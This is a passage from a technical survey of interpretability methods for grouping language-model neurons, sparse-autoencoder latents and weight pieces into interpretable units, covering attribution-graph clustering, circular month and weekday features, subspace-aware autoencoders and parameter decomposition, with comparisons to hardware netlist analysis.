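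2ab / (a + b) = a × 2b / (a + b)

and the last fraction lies between 1 and 2. Under both rules, then, strong agreement on one side cannot make up for weak agreement on the other. LADA is less strict afterwards, because its final merge score adds the two similarities, with more weight on predecessors. ADAG treats inputs and outputs equally throughout.

The programs look at different inputs and outputs, however. LADA compares the flip-flops immediately before and after each group, while ADAG compares the words of the prompt and the final logits. Suppose that a circuit contains a simple chain:

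```
"Dallas" -> A -> B -> "Austin"
```

Neurons A and B both get all their input from "Dallas" and affect only "Austin", so ADAG gives them a similarity of 1. LADA's measure would be 0, because A's predecessor is "Dallas" and B's is A. ADAG calculates the connections between neurons but does not use them for grouping, so it can merge successive steps of a computation. This may be why it produced a single group for Dallas and Texas, which the researchers had kept apart by hand, although 64 groups may also have been too few for questions about so many states.

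ADAG's profiles also depend on the prompts, so two neurons with the same profile in every question about capitals might do different things in a conversation about cooking. LADA does not have to run the chip, because the neighbours of a flip-flop are fixed in the netlist. An engineer who compared flip-flops only by their behaviour in a few recorded runs would have a problem similar to ADAG's, since two registers might happen to hold the same values in those runs.

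The programs also determine the number of groups differently. In LADA, the number of registers follows from the merge threshold, which Xu and Pagliarini could tune against known register names. ADAG's user has to set the number directly, as REPCA's user did, and has no such names to tune it against. The closest available reference is the set of hand-made groups for the Dallas question, which Arora and colleagues used to test labels rather than clusters.

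The silhouette score cannot replace a reference grouping, because it measures distances between the same profiles that ADAG used to form the groups. If a program merges two registers in a netlist that have exactly the same neighbours, each flip-flop is at distance 0 from all the others in its group. The silhouette is then a perfect 1, although NMI would penalise the merger because it compares the groups with the reference.

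### Grouping by description

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to group latents, mainly transcoder latents from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first writes a description of each latent from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents and proposes groups, assigns the remaining latents in batches, and merges or removes groups that do not seem useful. Unlike ADAG, this method can leave a latent ungrouped. Each diagram costs about 5 to 60 cents, while a person may need one to two hours to make one.

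The researchers compared the automatic groups with human groups from 15 annotated diagrams. In one test, a language model was given the description of a group and ten descriptions of latents, and had to pick the one that belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method because that method formed its groups from such descriptions. In another test, the model had to pick out texts that activated members of the group, and both methods scored 82%.

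The method also found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. However, GPT-5 mini is given the question and can probably infer that Dallas is in Texas, which is a strong hint about which group to look for. Steering provides better evidence, because suppressing the intermediate group generally made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

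Addition problems showed that a group can be coherent, and easy for a language model to recognise, without explaining anything about the computation. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. On about 200 addition problems, the automatic method produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most had names that referred to a digit or to something like the plus sign. On a sample of these problems, the groups still scored 87% on the test of matching descriptions, against 10% for guessing.

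When Patel and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma's neurons, it grouped only 22% of them, compared with 60% of the transcoder latents. They suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. The percentages are not directly comparable, because they kept about 148 neurons per question but only 45 latents, so the neurons probably included more unimportant units. The method grouped similar numbers of each, 32 neurons and 27 latents. But for at least one question, about Burlington, the neuron version had no group for the intermediate state, Vermont, while the transcoder version did. So a circuit can need few neurons and still be hard to describe neuron by neuron.

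### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Descriptions summarise how a unit behaves across all kinds of text, which may have little to do with its role in one question. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead test each unit on four or five short texts related to the question. For the Dallas question, these probes include the statements that a major city in Texas is Dallas and that the capital city of Texas is Austin. Birardi and Paulo also used Gemma-2-2B, with latents from a dictionary that spans several layers.

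The program notes which token activates each latent most strongly in each probe, then applies fixed rules in order:

- If the latent peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, it is a detector for that word.
- If it is in a later layer and peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", it promotes a nearby content word, usually the next one.
- If its activation is spread over much of the text, it represents a relationship.
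- Most of the others represent a broader concept.

Latents with the same role and the same associated word form a supernode. For example, one latent peaked on "is" in the original question, which suggested that it detected that word. In the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the program labelled it "Say (capital)". Readers can see which rule produced each label.

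To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. In a question about Fort Wayne, for example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota, then checked whether the model named Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis. They compared this with intervening on random latents from the same layers and on the most influential latents regardless of label. The table gives the share of swaps that succeeded.

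| Type of question | Labelled groups | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a work's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These are the best results after trying seven combinations of groups for each swap and adjusting the strength. With one fixed combination and strength, only 31% of the swaps between states succeeded. The random latents had three attempts per swap and the same adjustment of strength, so extra attempts can't explain such a large gap for the states and books.

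Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with human ones only for the Dallas question. The program's groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, and the human groups did so for 38. The human groups used an average of 4 latents per swap, compared with about 97 for the program's groups. Many of the program's latents may therefore add little to a swap, even if they belong in the groups. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for finding where a model stores facts, uses the probe method to form its own groups.

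The probe method has no setting for the number of groups, but Birardi and Paulo chose its four roles. They checked this choice by clustering about 8,000 latents according to their responses. One standard method gave 8 clusters, another gave 10 and a third gave 13. They regard their four roles as a deliberately coarse version of this finer structure. All three methods used the same measurements, and nobody has a list of the model's real roles that could show which number is right.

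## Months, days and other features that need several directions

Some features seem to need two or more directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can spread one of these features over a dozen latents. The researcher then has to work out which latents belong together, a task much like grouping a circuit's wires into words. This would be unnecessary if every feature had exactly one direction, because a well-trained SAE would give each feature its own latent.

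### Why months need a plane

If a model placed the months in order along a single direction, December and January would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. A circle avoids this. Month m then sits at

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

and the model needs two directions, one for each coordinate.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In both models, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

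Two unrelated features with one direction each also span a plane, so the researchers needed a way to tell such a pair from a single two-dimensional feature. They count a feature as reducible if some rotation splits its coordinates into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while a model might give each breed of dog its own direction, with only one active at a time. The two coordinates of a month are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Both are also active for most months.

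Real activations are too noisy to meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each of 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents came to being irreducible. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Moving a day around the ring

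A model may contain a ring without using it. GPT-2 has a ring of weekdays, but it correctly completed only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly completed 31 of the 49, and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months, so the researchers could test whether its answers depend on the ring.

They fitted a plane to Mistral's activations at the name of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model reads the day from this plane, moving Monday to Thursday's point should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this intervention shifted the logits towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that position. It stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the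 prompt.

The researchers also tried points that no real day occupies, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. The pattern of answers suggests that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. A plane taken from a cluster of SAE latents worked nearly as well as the fitted one. In layer 8, the new answer's logit was on average 2.01 above the old answer's with the SAE plane, compared with 2.58 with the fitted plane.

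It is less clear whether the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the point for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the angle also encoded the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim saw similar shifts in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) but doubt this explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to the time of day, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours.

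When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring at constant speed in an early layer, the model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Sentences that expressed doubt between two days moved the activation from one of those days towards the centre of the ring, not into the gap between them. The weekdays still need a plane, but they look more like a word that can take seven values than like a continuous quantity.

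### How one feature becomes many latents

Suppose that a feature's values fill a circle and that an SAE can use only one latent at a time to represent it. Each latent reconstructs only the values near its own direction, so the SAE needs many of them to cover the circle. This is feature splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of directions:

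L ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

Here

- L is the smallest number of directions that can reconstruct every value of the feature
- d is the number of dimensions that the feature occupies
- k is the number of directions that may be active for it at once, from 1 to d − 1
- t is the length of the feature's activation vectors
- ε is the largest error allowed, measured as a distance
- C is a positive constant that depends on d, k and the range of the feature's values, but not on ε.

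For a ring, d is 2. With k = 1 the exponent is 1, so ten times the accuracy requires about ten times as many directions. We can check this for a full circle. If activations may be negative, as the theorem allows, N evenly spaced directions put every point within 90/N degrees of the nearest line, and the largest error is t sin(90°/N). Keeping the error to 10% of t takes 16 directions, and keeping it to 1% takes 158. ReLU latents cannot be negative, so an SAE that uses them needs about twice as many directions.

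When d is 3 and k is still 1, the exponent is 2. If the values fill a sphere, each direction covers two caps on opposite sides. At 10% error, the two caps make up about 1/200 of the surface, and at 1% error, about 1/20,000.

| Values of the feature | Active at once | Directions for 10% error | Directions for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (d = 2) | 1 | 16 | 158 |
| Sphere (d = 3) | 1 | at least 200 | at least 20,000 |
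| Circle (d = 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere (d = 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Once k reaches d, the feature's own axes reconstruct every value exactly and the problem disappears.

The theorem assumes that the feature takes every value in some continuous patch of its space, all at the same length t. It also requires ε to be small compared with the patch, and it applies the error limit to the worst case, not the average. Seven isolated weekdays do not fill a patch, and seven latents could reconstruct them exactly, so the number of latents would not grow beyond seven however small ε became. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the theorem does not strictly apply to weekdays, although an SAE may still give each day its own latent.

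The limit k also applies to a single feature, whereas a real SAE limits or penalises the total number of active latents and may use several of them for one feature. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several features and noise by adding an allowance for noise and interference to ε, which weakens the bound.

Their other result concerns the ℓ1 penalty, the penalty on the sum of an SAE's activations, which favoured latents for mixtures in the colour network. It can also favour extra latents on a ring. Two perpendicular latents could represent the whole ring, but a value of length 1 halfway between them needs a total activation of 1.41, while an extra latent that points straight at it needs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's space lowers the average objective, provided that the values are spread evenly over a circle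 or sphere and the penalty is not too large. The covering theorem shows when splitting is unavoidable, but splitting can lower the average objective even when it is avoidable. The proof assumes the best possible activations for every input, so it does not cover SAEs that just keep the largest latents. It also does not show that training must end with a split feature.

SAEs trained on language models do split features, but less neatly than in the theory. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. Recovering most of the structure of features such as years, colours and temperatures took many more latents than the features had dimensions. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit of a year, and so were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

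### A decoder hides a word in the same way

A digital circuit can do something similar to a word. (This comparison is ours and does not come from the SAE papers.) A decoder for an n-bit word has 2ⁿ output lines, one for each value. For a 2-bit word with bits w1 and w0, the lines are

```
y0 = NOT w1 AND NOT w0
y1 = NOT w1 AND w0
y2 = w1 AND NOT w0
y3 = w1 AND w0
```

An 8-bit word needs 256 lines, one for each value, and a 2-bit word needs four, y0 to y3. Suppose an analyst can see only these four lines. Each is easy to interpret, since y2 means that the value is 2, but the analyst can't tell from any one line that all four belong to the same word. Grouping wires that are on at the same time would fail, because no two of these ever are. The analyst can instead identify the group from the fact that exactly one of them is on at any time. The bits are then easy to recover. For example, w1 is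 y2 OR y3.

A set of latents that each respond to one month has the same problem, but it differs from the decoder in two ways. First, the decoder is part of the chip, and an engineer can trace its lines back to w1 and w0. The latents are part of the researcher's tool, so the network itself may not split the feature. Second, the decoder has a fixed number of lines, whereas a continuous feature may need more latents each time the researcher wants a smaller error.

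### Selecting whole groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE that turns groups of directions on and off together. They call it a Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder, or SASA. Each group i has r directions, and the program computes

p_i = E_i h

where h is the model's activation and E_i is a table of weights that turns it into r numbers. The program keeps the s groups with the longest lists p_i, measured as vectors, and sets the others to zero. It then reconstructs the activation as the sum of D_i p_i over the groups it kept, where D_i holds the group's directions. A ring can use two coordinates of one group and still count as one active unit. Training also penalises the sum of the singular values of D_i E_i, which encourages a group to use fewer dimensions when its feature needs fewer.

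The researchers prove that the best solution puts a whole feature into one group when there is only one feature, its values are spread evenly over a sphere, and one group is active. They have not proved this for activations that mix several features, as a language model's do.

They first tested SASA on artificial activations containing 256 known features, each with 1 to 16 dimensions, with four features active at a time. They compared SASA with a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents. The table gives the average number of latents or groups that accounted for most of a feature, for each number of dimensions.

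| Method | Active numbers | 1 dim. | 4 dim. | 8 dim. | 12 dim. | 16 dim. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK latents | 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| TopK latents | 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| SASA groups of 16 | 64 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| SASA groups of 8 | 32 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With 64 active latents, the TopK SAE used about two per dimension, probably one for each sign. With 32, it spread each 16-dimensional feature over hundreds of latents and still explained only 47% of the feature's variation, compared with 83% for SASA. This fits the covering theorem, which predicts trouble when the number of active latents is too small for a feature's dimensions. But SASA was less accurate for one-dimensional features. With 32 active numbers, it explained 92% of their variation, while the TopK SAE explained almost all of it.

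### Months in Mistral and absorption in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on Mistral 7B. Around the ring of months, the largest contributions came from twelve SAE latents but only two SASA groups. Among the units that responded to the names of months, the twelve latents accounted for 28% of the activity and the two groups for 67%. The average positions of the months inside the main group formed a complete ring in calendar order. The two groups have eight directions each, so they use more directions than the twelve latents do, but SASA has the advantage here that its directions are already grouped.

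For GPT-2, the researchers trained SASA and three standard kinds of SAE on the same amount of text, with 24,576 directions and about 120 active numbers each. They measured absorption, a failure closely related to splitting. For example, an SAE's latent for words that start with L might stay inactive for "lion" because a more specific latent already covers that word. Anyone who relied on the general latent would miss "lion". The researchers tested for absorption on first letters and on ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours.

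| Measure | SASA | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Average absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member from up to six numbers | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The last row shows how much worse GPT-2 predicted text when the researchers replaced its activations with the reconstructions. On a scale where 100% means no loss, the loss was 1.3 points with SASA and 0.3 with the best standard SAE. A group was also harder to describe in words than a single latent, perhaps because it covers several related values.

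SASA did better on concept families at every dictionary size and every number of active units tested. The scoring gives it some advantage, because it counts a whole group of six directions as one unit. The first-letter result depended on the settings. With 60 active numbers instead of 120, one of the standard SAEs had slightly less absorption than SASA.

In Mistral, average first-letter absorption fell from 66.1% with the earlier SAE to 25.9% with SASA, and SASA's reconstructions were slightly better. This comparison is less controlled because the two dictionaries differed in size, training data and number of active units.

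The researchers also intervened on Mistral using one group for months and another for weekdays. In prompts that called for a month, removing the part of the activation inside the month group's space lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. In prompts about an unrelated noun, adding the group's average direction for months raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. Adding vectors of the same size from other groups, or in random directions, raised it to no more than 7.2%. The results for weekdays were similar. These experiments show that the groups affect whether Mistral names a month or weekday at all. Unlike the earlier interventions on the ring, they do not test whether the position within a group determines which month or weekday Mistral names.

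### Choosing the width of a group

SASA's user has to choose r, the number of directions per group, before training. This resembles telling DANA what size of register to expect, except that a hardware engineer may know that a processor has 32-bit registers, and nobody knows in advance how many dimensions a language model's features have. The choice matters. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with several widths on GPT-2, using a dictionary of 12,288 directions, and measured average absorption for the concept families:

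| Group width | 60 active numbers | 120 active numbers | 240 active numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| 6 | 5.5% | 25.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | not tested | 5.1% | 50.5% |

Wider groups usually did better, but with 240 active numbers a width of 6 beat a width of 8. For first letters, narrow groups sometimes did better. With 30 active numbers, absorption was 7.7% at a width of 2 and 14.9% at a width of 6. The penalty meant to shrink oversized groups only partly corrects for a wrong guess about width. In a test with groups of ten directions, it reduced the dimensions a group used for a one-dimensional feature from about seven to about four.

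A dictionary could instead contain groups of different widths and let training match them to features. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tried this with a closely related design, using artificial features with known shapes. They mixed groups of one, two and three directions, but training failed to match them to the features under any of the four selection rules they tried. With the plain rule, the widest groups were selected too often because their vectors tend to be longer. After they corrected for length, single directions were selected too often. They think a feature becomes attached to a group early in training and stays there because moving it would temporarily worsen the reconstruction.

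Even when every group had the same suitable width and there were exactly as many groups as features, some features split across two groups. Which features split varied between training runs. A group that was too wide sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a rule that stops overlapping groups from being active together, which raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%.

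### Grouping the latents after training

A researcher who already has an ordinary SAE can instead look for latents that belong together, which is how Engels and colleagues found the rings. They linked latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering. If twelve latents lie 30 degrees apart on a ring, neighbours have a similarity of 0.87, so the links form a chain around the ring, even though latents on opposite sides have a similarity of −1. But four latents at right angles can also cover a ring, and their neighbours have a similarity of 0, so the threshold method would leave them separate.

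Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend comparing when latents are active instead of comparing their directions. For each pair, their method estimates whether one latent makes the other more or less likely to be active, after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. Strong links of either sign count as evidence that two latents belong together. Negative links count because latents that cover different parts of one feature tend to exclude one another, like the output lines of a decoder circuit. On latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures, these links separated the three features clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small, with three latents per feature. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

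Activity can also mislead, because unrelated features often occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram measured how much of each artificial feature's variation a method recovered. When features occurred independently, single SAE latents recovered 36%, latents grouped after training recovered up to 65%, and a dictionary trained with groups recovered 77%. When some features tended to occur together, the best result for grouping after training fell to 59%, while the dictionary trained with groups stayed at 77%.

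Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered a whole dictionary to find where a model stores probabilities, and checked the results against controls. A model that must track which of three hidden states produced a text can represent the three probabilities as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre means all three are equally likely. Other researchers had found such shapes in small networks trained on artificial sequences.

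Levinson took an existing SAE with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2-9B and grouped latents whose directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional space. The number of clusters was again set in advance, at 512 in one run and 768 in another. After fitting triangles and similar shapes with more corners to the clusters, Levinson selected 13 for testing. As a control, Levinson ran the same procedure on random groups of latents of the same sizes, and three of these also passed the geometric screening.

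A good geometric fit is weak evidence that a cluster encodes a mixture, because latents that each respond to a different kind of text can also form a triangle. If the cluster does encode a mixture, the position inside the triangle should predict the model's next token better than any single latent does. Five of the 13 clusters passed this test near the corners or in the interior, and two of them passed in both places. None of the three random groups passed. That difference is not very convincing with so few controls, because if real and random clusters were equally likely to pass, all three random ones would still fail about 29% of the time. The test also somewhat favors the triangle, since a position in it contains two independent numbers and a single latent provides only one.

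Only one of the five clusters also had a steering result in its favour, a group of six latents that seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. Steering along it produced the intended kind of text 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the best random group. The second-person corner of its triangle was hard to recognise even in ordinary text. Inside the triangle, where a real mixture should matter most, the best single latent predicted the next token better than the position did.

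## Grouping pieces of a language model's weights

Neurons, latents and directions describe a network's activations, but researchers can also take apart the weights that produce them. This is more like grouping a circuit's gates into components than grouping its wires into words.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, to break each weight matrix of a small language model into simple pieces. An optional further step joins pieces from different matrices into larger components.

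### Dividing one matrix

A weight matrix W turns a list of activations x into a new list, Wx. VPD writes the matrix as a sum of pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has a read direction v and a write direction u. It takes the dot product of the activations with v and outputs the resulting number times u. The piece is therefore a rank-one matrix, so its output always lies along u.

We can try this on the invented layer in which French text produced the activations (2, 1) and computer code produced (1, 2). Suppose that the layer's input is (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for code, and ignore the nonlinear function. The weight matrix and three ways to divide it are:

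```
W               =  | 2  1 |
                   | 1  2 |

by input        =  | 2  0 |  +  | 0  1 |
                   | 1  0 |     | 0  2 |

by neuron       =  | 2  1 |  +  | 0  0 |
                   | 0  0 |     | 1  2 |

sum/difference  =  | 1.5  1.5 |  +  |  0.5 -0.5 |
                   | 1.5  1.5 |     | -0.5  0.5 |
```

In all three divisions, the pieces are rank-one and add up to W. For French input, the division by input needs only its left-hand piece, because the other outputs (0, 0). In the other two divisions, both pieces contribute to the output. So if we want to use as few pieces as possible at a time, we should divide by input. This also separates French from code, even though both features use both neurons.

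VPD can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. This matters under superposition, where a matrix that reads three colours from two numbers may need a piece for each colour.

### The four demands

Bushnaq and colleagues want the pieces to meet four demands:

- they add up to the original weights
- few of them matter for any one input
- the others can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination without changing the output
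- each is as simple as possible.

VPD adds a leftover piece for each matrix so that the pieces sum exactly to the matrix, and training keeps this leftover piece small. A separate neural network takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece an importance g, from 0 to 1, at every token. Training penalises high values of g to keep few pieces in use.

VPD tests removal by multiplying each piece by

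m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, and a piece with an importance of 0 may be present in any amount. Training chooses some values of r at random. An adversary chooses others by searching for the values that change the model's output most. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to keep the output close to the original.

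Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be easier, but it would let false pieces through. Suppose we add two pieces, M and −M, to the division by input, where every entry of M is 1.5. The pieces still sum to W. A text that contains both French and code has the input (1, 1), and the right output is (3, 3). M alone produces (3, 3), so a method that removed all the other pieces at once could count M as the only important piece, instead of one piece for French and one for code. The SAE latents for pairs of colours came from the same kind of shortcut. But if we remove only −M and the code piece, M and the French piece together produce (5, 4), and VPD's training penalises this error.

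The rank-one form already keeps the pieces fairly simple, but one piece can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to

s log₂(1 + s)

where s is roughly the number of tokens in a batch for which the piece matters. A piece that matters for 400 tokens costs about 3,459, while two pieces that matter for 200 tokens each cost about 3,060 together. If the two jobs occur on different tokens, it is cheaper to separate them.

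### Joining pieces by description length

A mechanism may need pieces from several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also provide a way to group them. It follows the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the grouping that gives the shortest description of the data. The cost of a grouping is

Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where

- k is the number of groups
- s_i is the number of tokens for which at least one piece of group i matters
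- r_i is the number of pieces in the group
- α is a setting chosen by the user.

Each time a group is active, the description must include log₂ k bits to identify it among the k groups, plus bits to describe its contents. A larger group needs more bits for its contents, so a high α favours small groups.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits. Pieces A and B each matter for 100 tokens, and for 90 of these tokens both matter. Separately, they cost

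2 × 100 × (10 + α) = 2,000 + 200α

A merged group would be active for 110 tokens and contain two pieces, so it would cost about

110 × (10 + 2α) = 1,100 + 220α

Merging lowers the cost if α is below 45. If A and B had only 50 tokens in common, the limit would be 5. (This ignores a small saving elsewhere, since every other group also becomes slightly shorter to name.)

The program starts with each piece in its own group and calculates how much every possible merge would change the objective, which it tries to minimize. It usually picks one of the best few merges, and picks the very best about 18% of the time, because always taking the best merge can lead to a poor final grouping. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

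This method groups pieces by when the model uses them, regardless of what they read or write. It is similar to grouping flip-flops by a shared enable signal and has a similar weakness. If the model always uses two unrelated mechanisms together, their pieces would end up in one group. The method also compares importances only at the same token. If a mechanism uses one piece at an early token and another at a later one, as attention often does, the method may not group them.

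### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers divided 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token. The query and key matrices in the attention layers got fewer pieces (512 each) than they have rows (768).

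With every piece switched on, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only the important pieces switched on, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. So the removed pieces contribute something, even if each one seems dispensable.

The researchers tested whether the pieces were interpretable by giving a language model several texts for which a piece mattered and one for which it did not, and asking it to pick out the odd one. The pieces scored about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders when the researchers discarded importances below 0.1, but much lower without this cutoff.

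VPD also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active units, in all three ways the researchers counted them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on the output of each layer. When the researchers gave both the same objective, the best transcoders did better, raising the prediction error by about 0.2, compared with 0.4 for VPD.

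Those transcoders worked well only under their training conditions. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations received activations that other transcoders had altered, the error rose by about 3. VPD's error rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the conditions tested. The transcoders' dependence on their training conditions suggests that they had partly learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, and such compensation does not explain how the original model works.

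Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for feature splitting by training VPD with half, twice and four times as many available pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the 9,972 above), while transcoders used more latents whenever they had more available. In a second test, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder closely matched more than one latent in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for the smallest and largest VPD runs. This is weaker evidence than the steady count, because VPD's pieces differ so much between runs that many have no close match, so few could match more than one.

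### Attention across several heads

In an attention head, a query at the current token and a key at an earlier token determine how much attention the earlier token gets, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves. Researchers usually study one head at a time. VPD's pieces cover all six heads in a layer, so a piece can act in several of them.

If q_c is the reading of query piece c at the current token, and k_d is the reading of key piece d at the earlier one, the attention score within one head is

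Σ q_c (u_c · u_d) k_d

summed over all pairs of pieces. (The full formula also rotates the directions according to the distance between the tokens.) The researchers could therefore examine one pair at a time.

In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece are active for nearly every token, and they interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece had no clear effect on average attention. This behaviour is therefore spread across heads, although one head shows it most strongly.

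The same query piece also interacts with a different key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. The query piece is therefore part of two behaviours, but the clustering step must assign it to one component. Dividing the weights separates French from code in our example, but it does not guarantee that every mechanism has its own pieces.

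### Editing emoticons by hand

Each piece has its own write direction, so a researcher can try to change what the piece does without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that mattered at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

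The edit worked but had side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had several pieces that dealt only with emoticons, so most edits would probably be harder.

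### Why the researchers rarely grouped the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the clustering step because single pieces were usually interpretable. In their study of how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >", for example, one component contained three pieces from two attention layers. All three responded mainly to left angle brackets, so their individual labels already suggested they belonged together.

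One bit of a 32-bit number in a hardware circuit means little without the other 31, but a piece of a language model's weights that matters only for left angle brackets is more like one output line of a decoder, which we can interpret without knowing the rest of the word.

However, knowing when the model uses a piece doesn't reveal the whole mechanism. The researchers' diagram for the bracket contains 158 pieces, too many to understand one by one. The test with the odd text also can't show whether a piece is complete, because half a mechanism may be active on exactly the same texts as the whole.

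Some pieces have no meaning of their own. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that when a mechanism needs several rank-one pieces, only their sum is fixed. The simplest case is a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged:

```
| 1  0 |  =  | 1  0 |  +  | 0  0 |
| 0  1 |     | 0  0 |     | 0  1 |

          =  | 0.5  0.5 |  +  |  0.5 -0.5 |
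             | 0.5  0.5 |     | -0.5  0.5 |
```

If the model always uses both pieces, none of the four demands favours one division over the other. An analyst has to join the pieces to see that the matrix copies its input. Nobody knows how common such mechanisms are in language models.

VPD finds different pieces when it starts from different random values, possibly because each run divides the same mechanisms differently. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece to the most similar one in another run and measured their cosine similarity. The average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. If the runs had divided the same mechanisms differently, joining the pieces should have made the runs agree much more closely, but the similarity for joined pieces was only 0.32. Either the clustering joined the wrong pieces or the runs found different mechanisms. The researchers did not tune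 α carefully, so poor clustering is quite possible.

They also suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. In a footnote, they say that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms would require first accepting the philosophical claim that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. In hardware, by contrast, at least whether a given register was intended is determined by the designer's source code, even if the engineer never sees it.

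### Six pieces or 150

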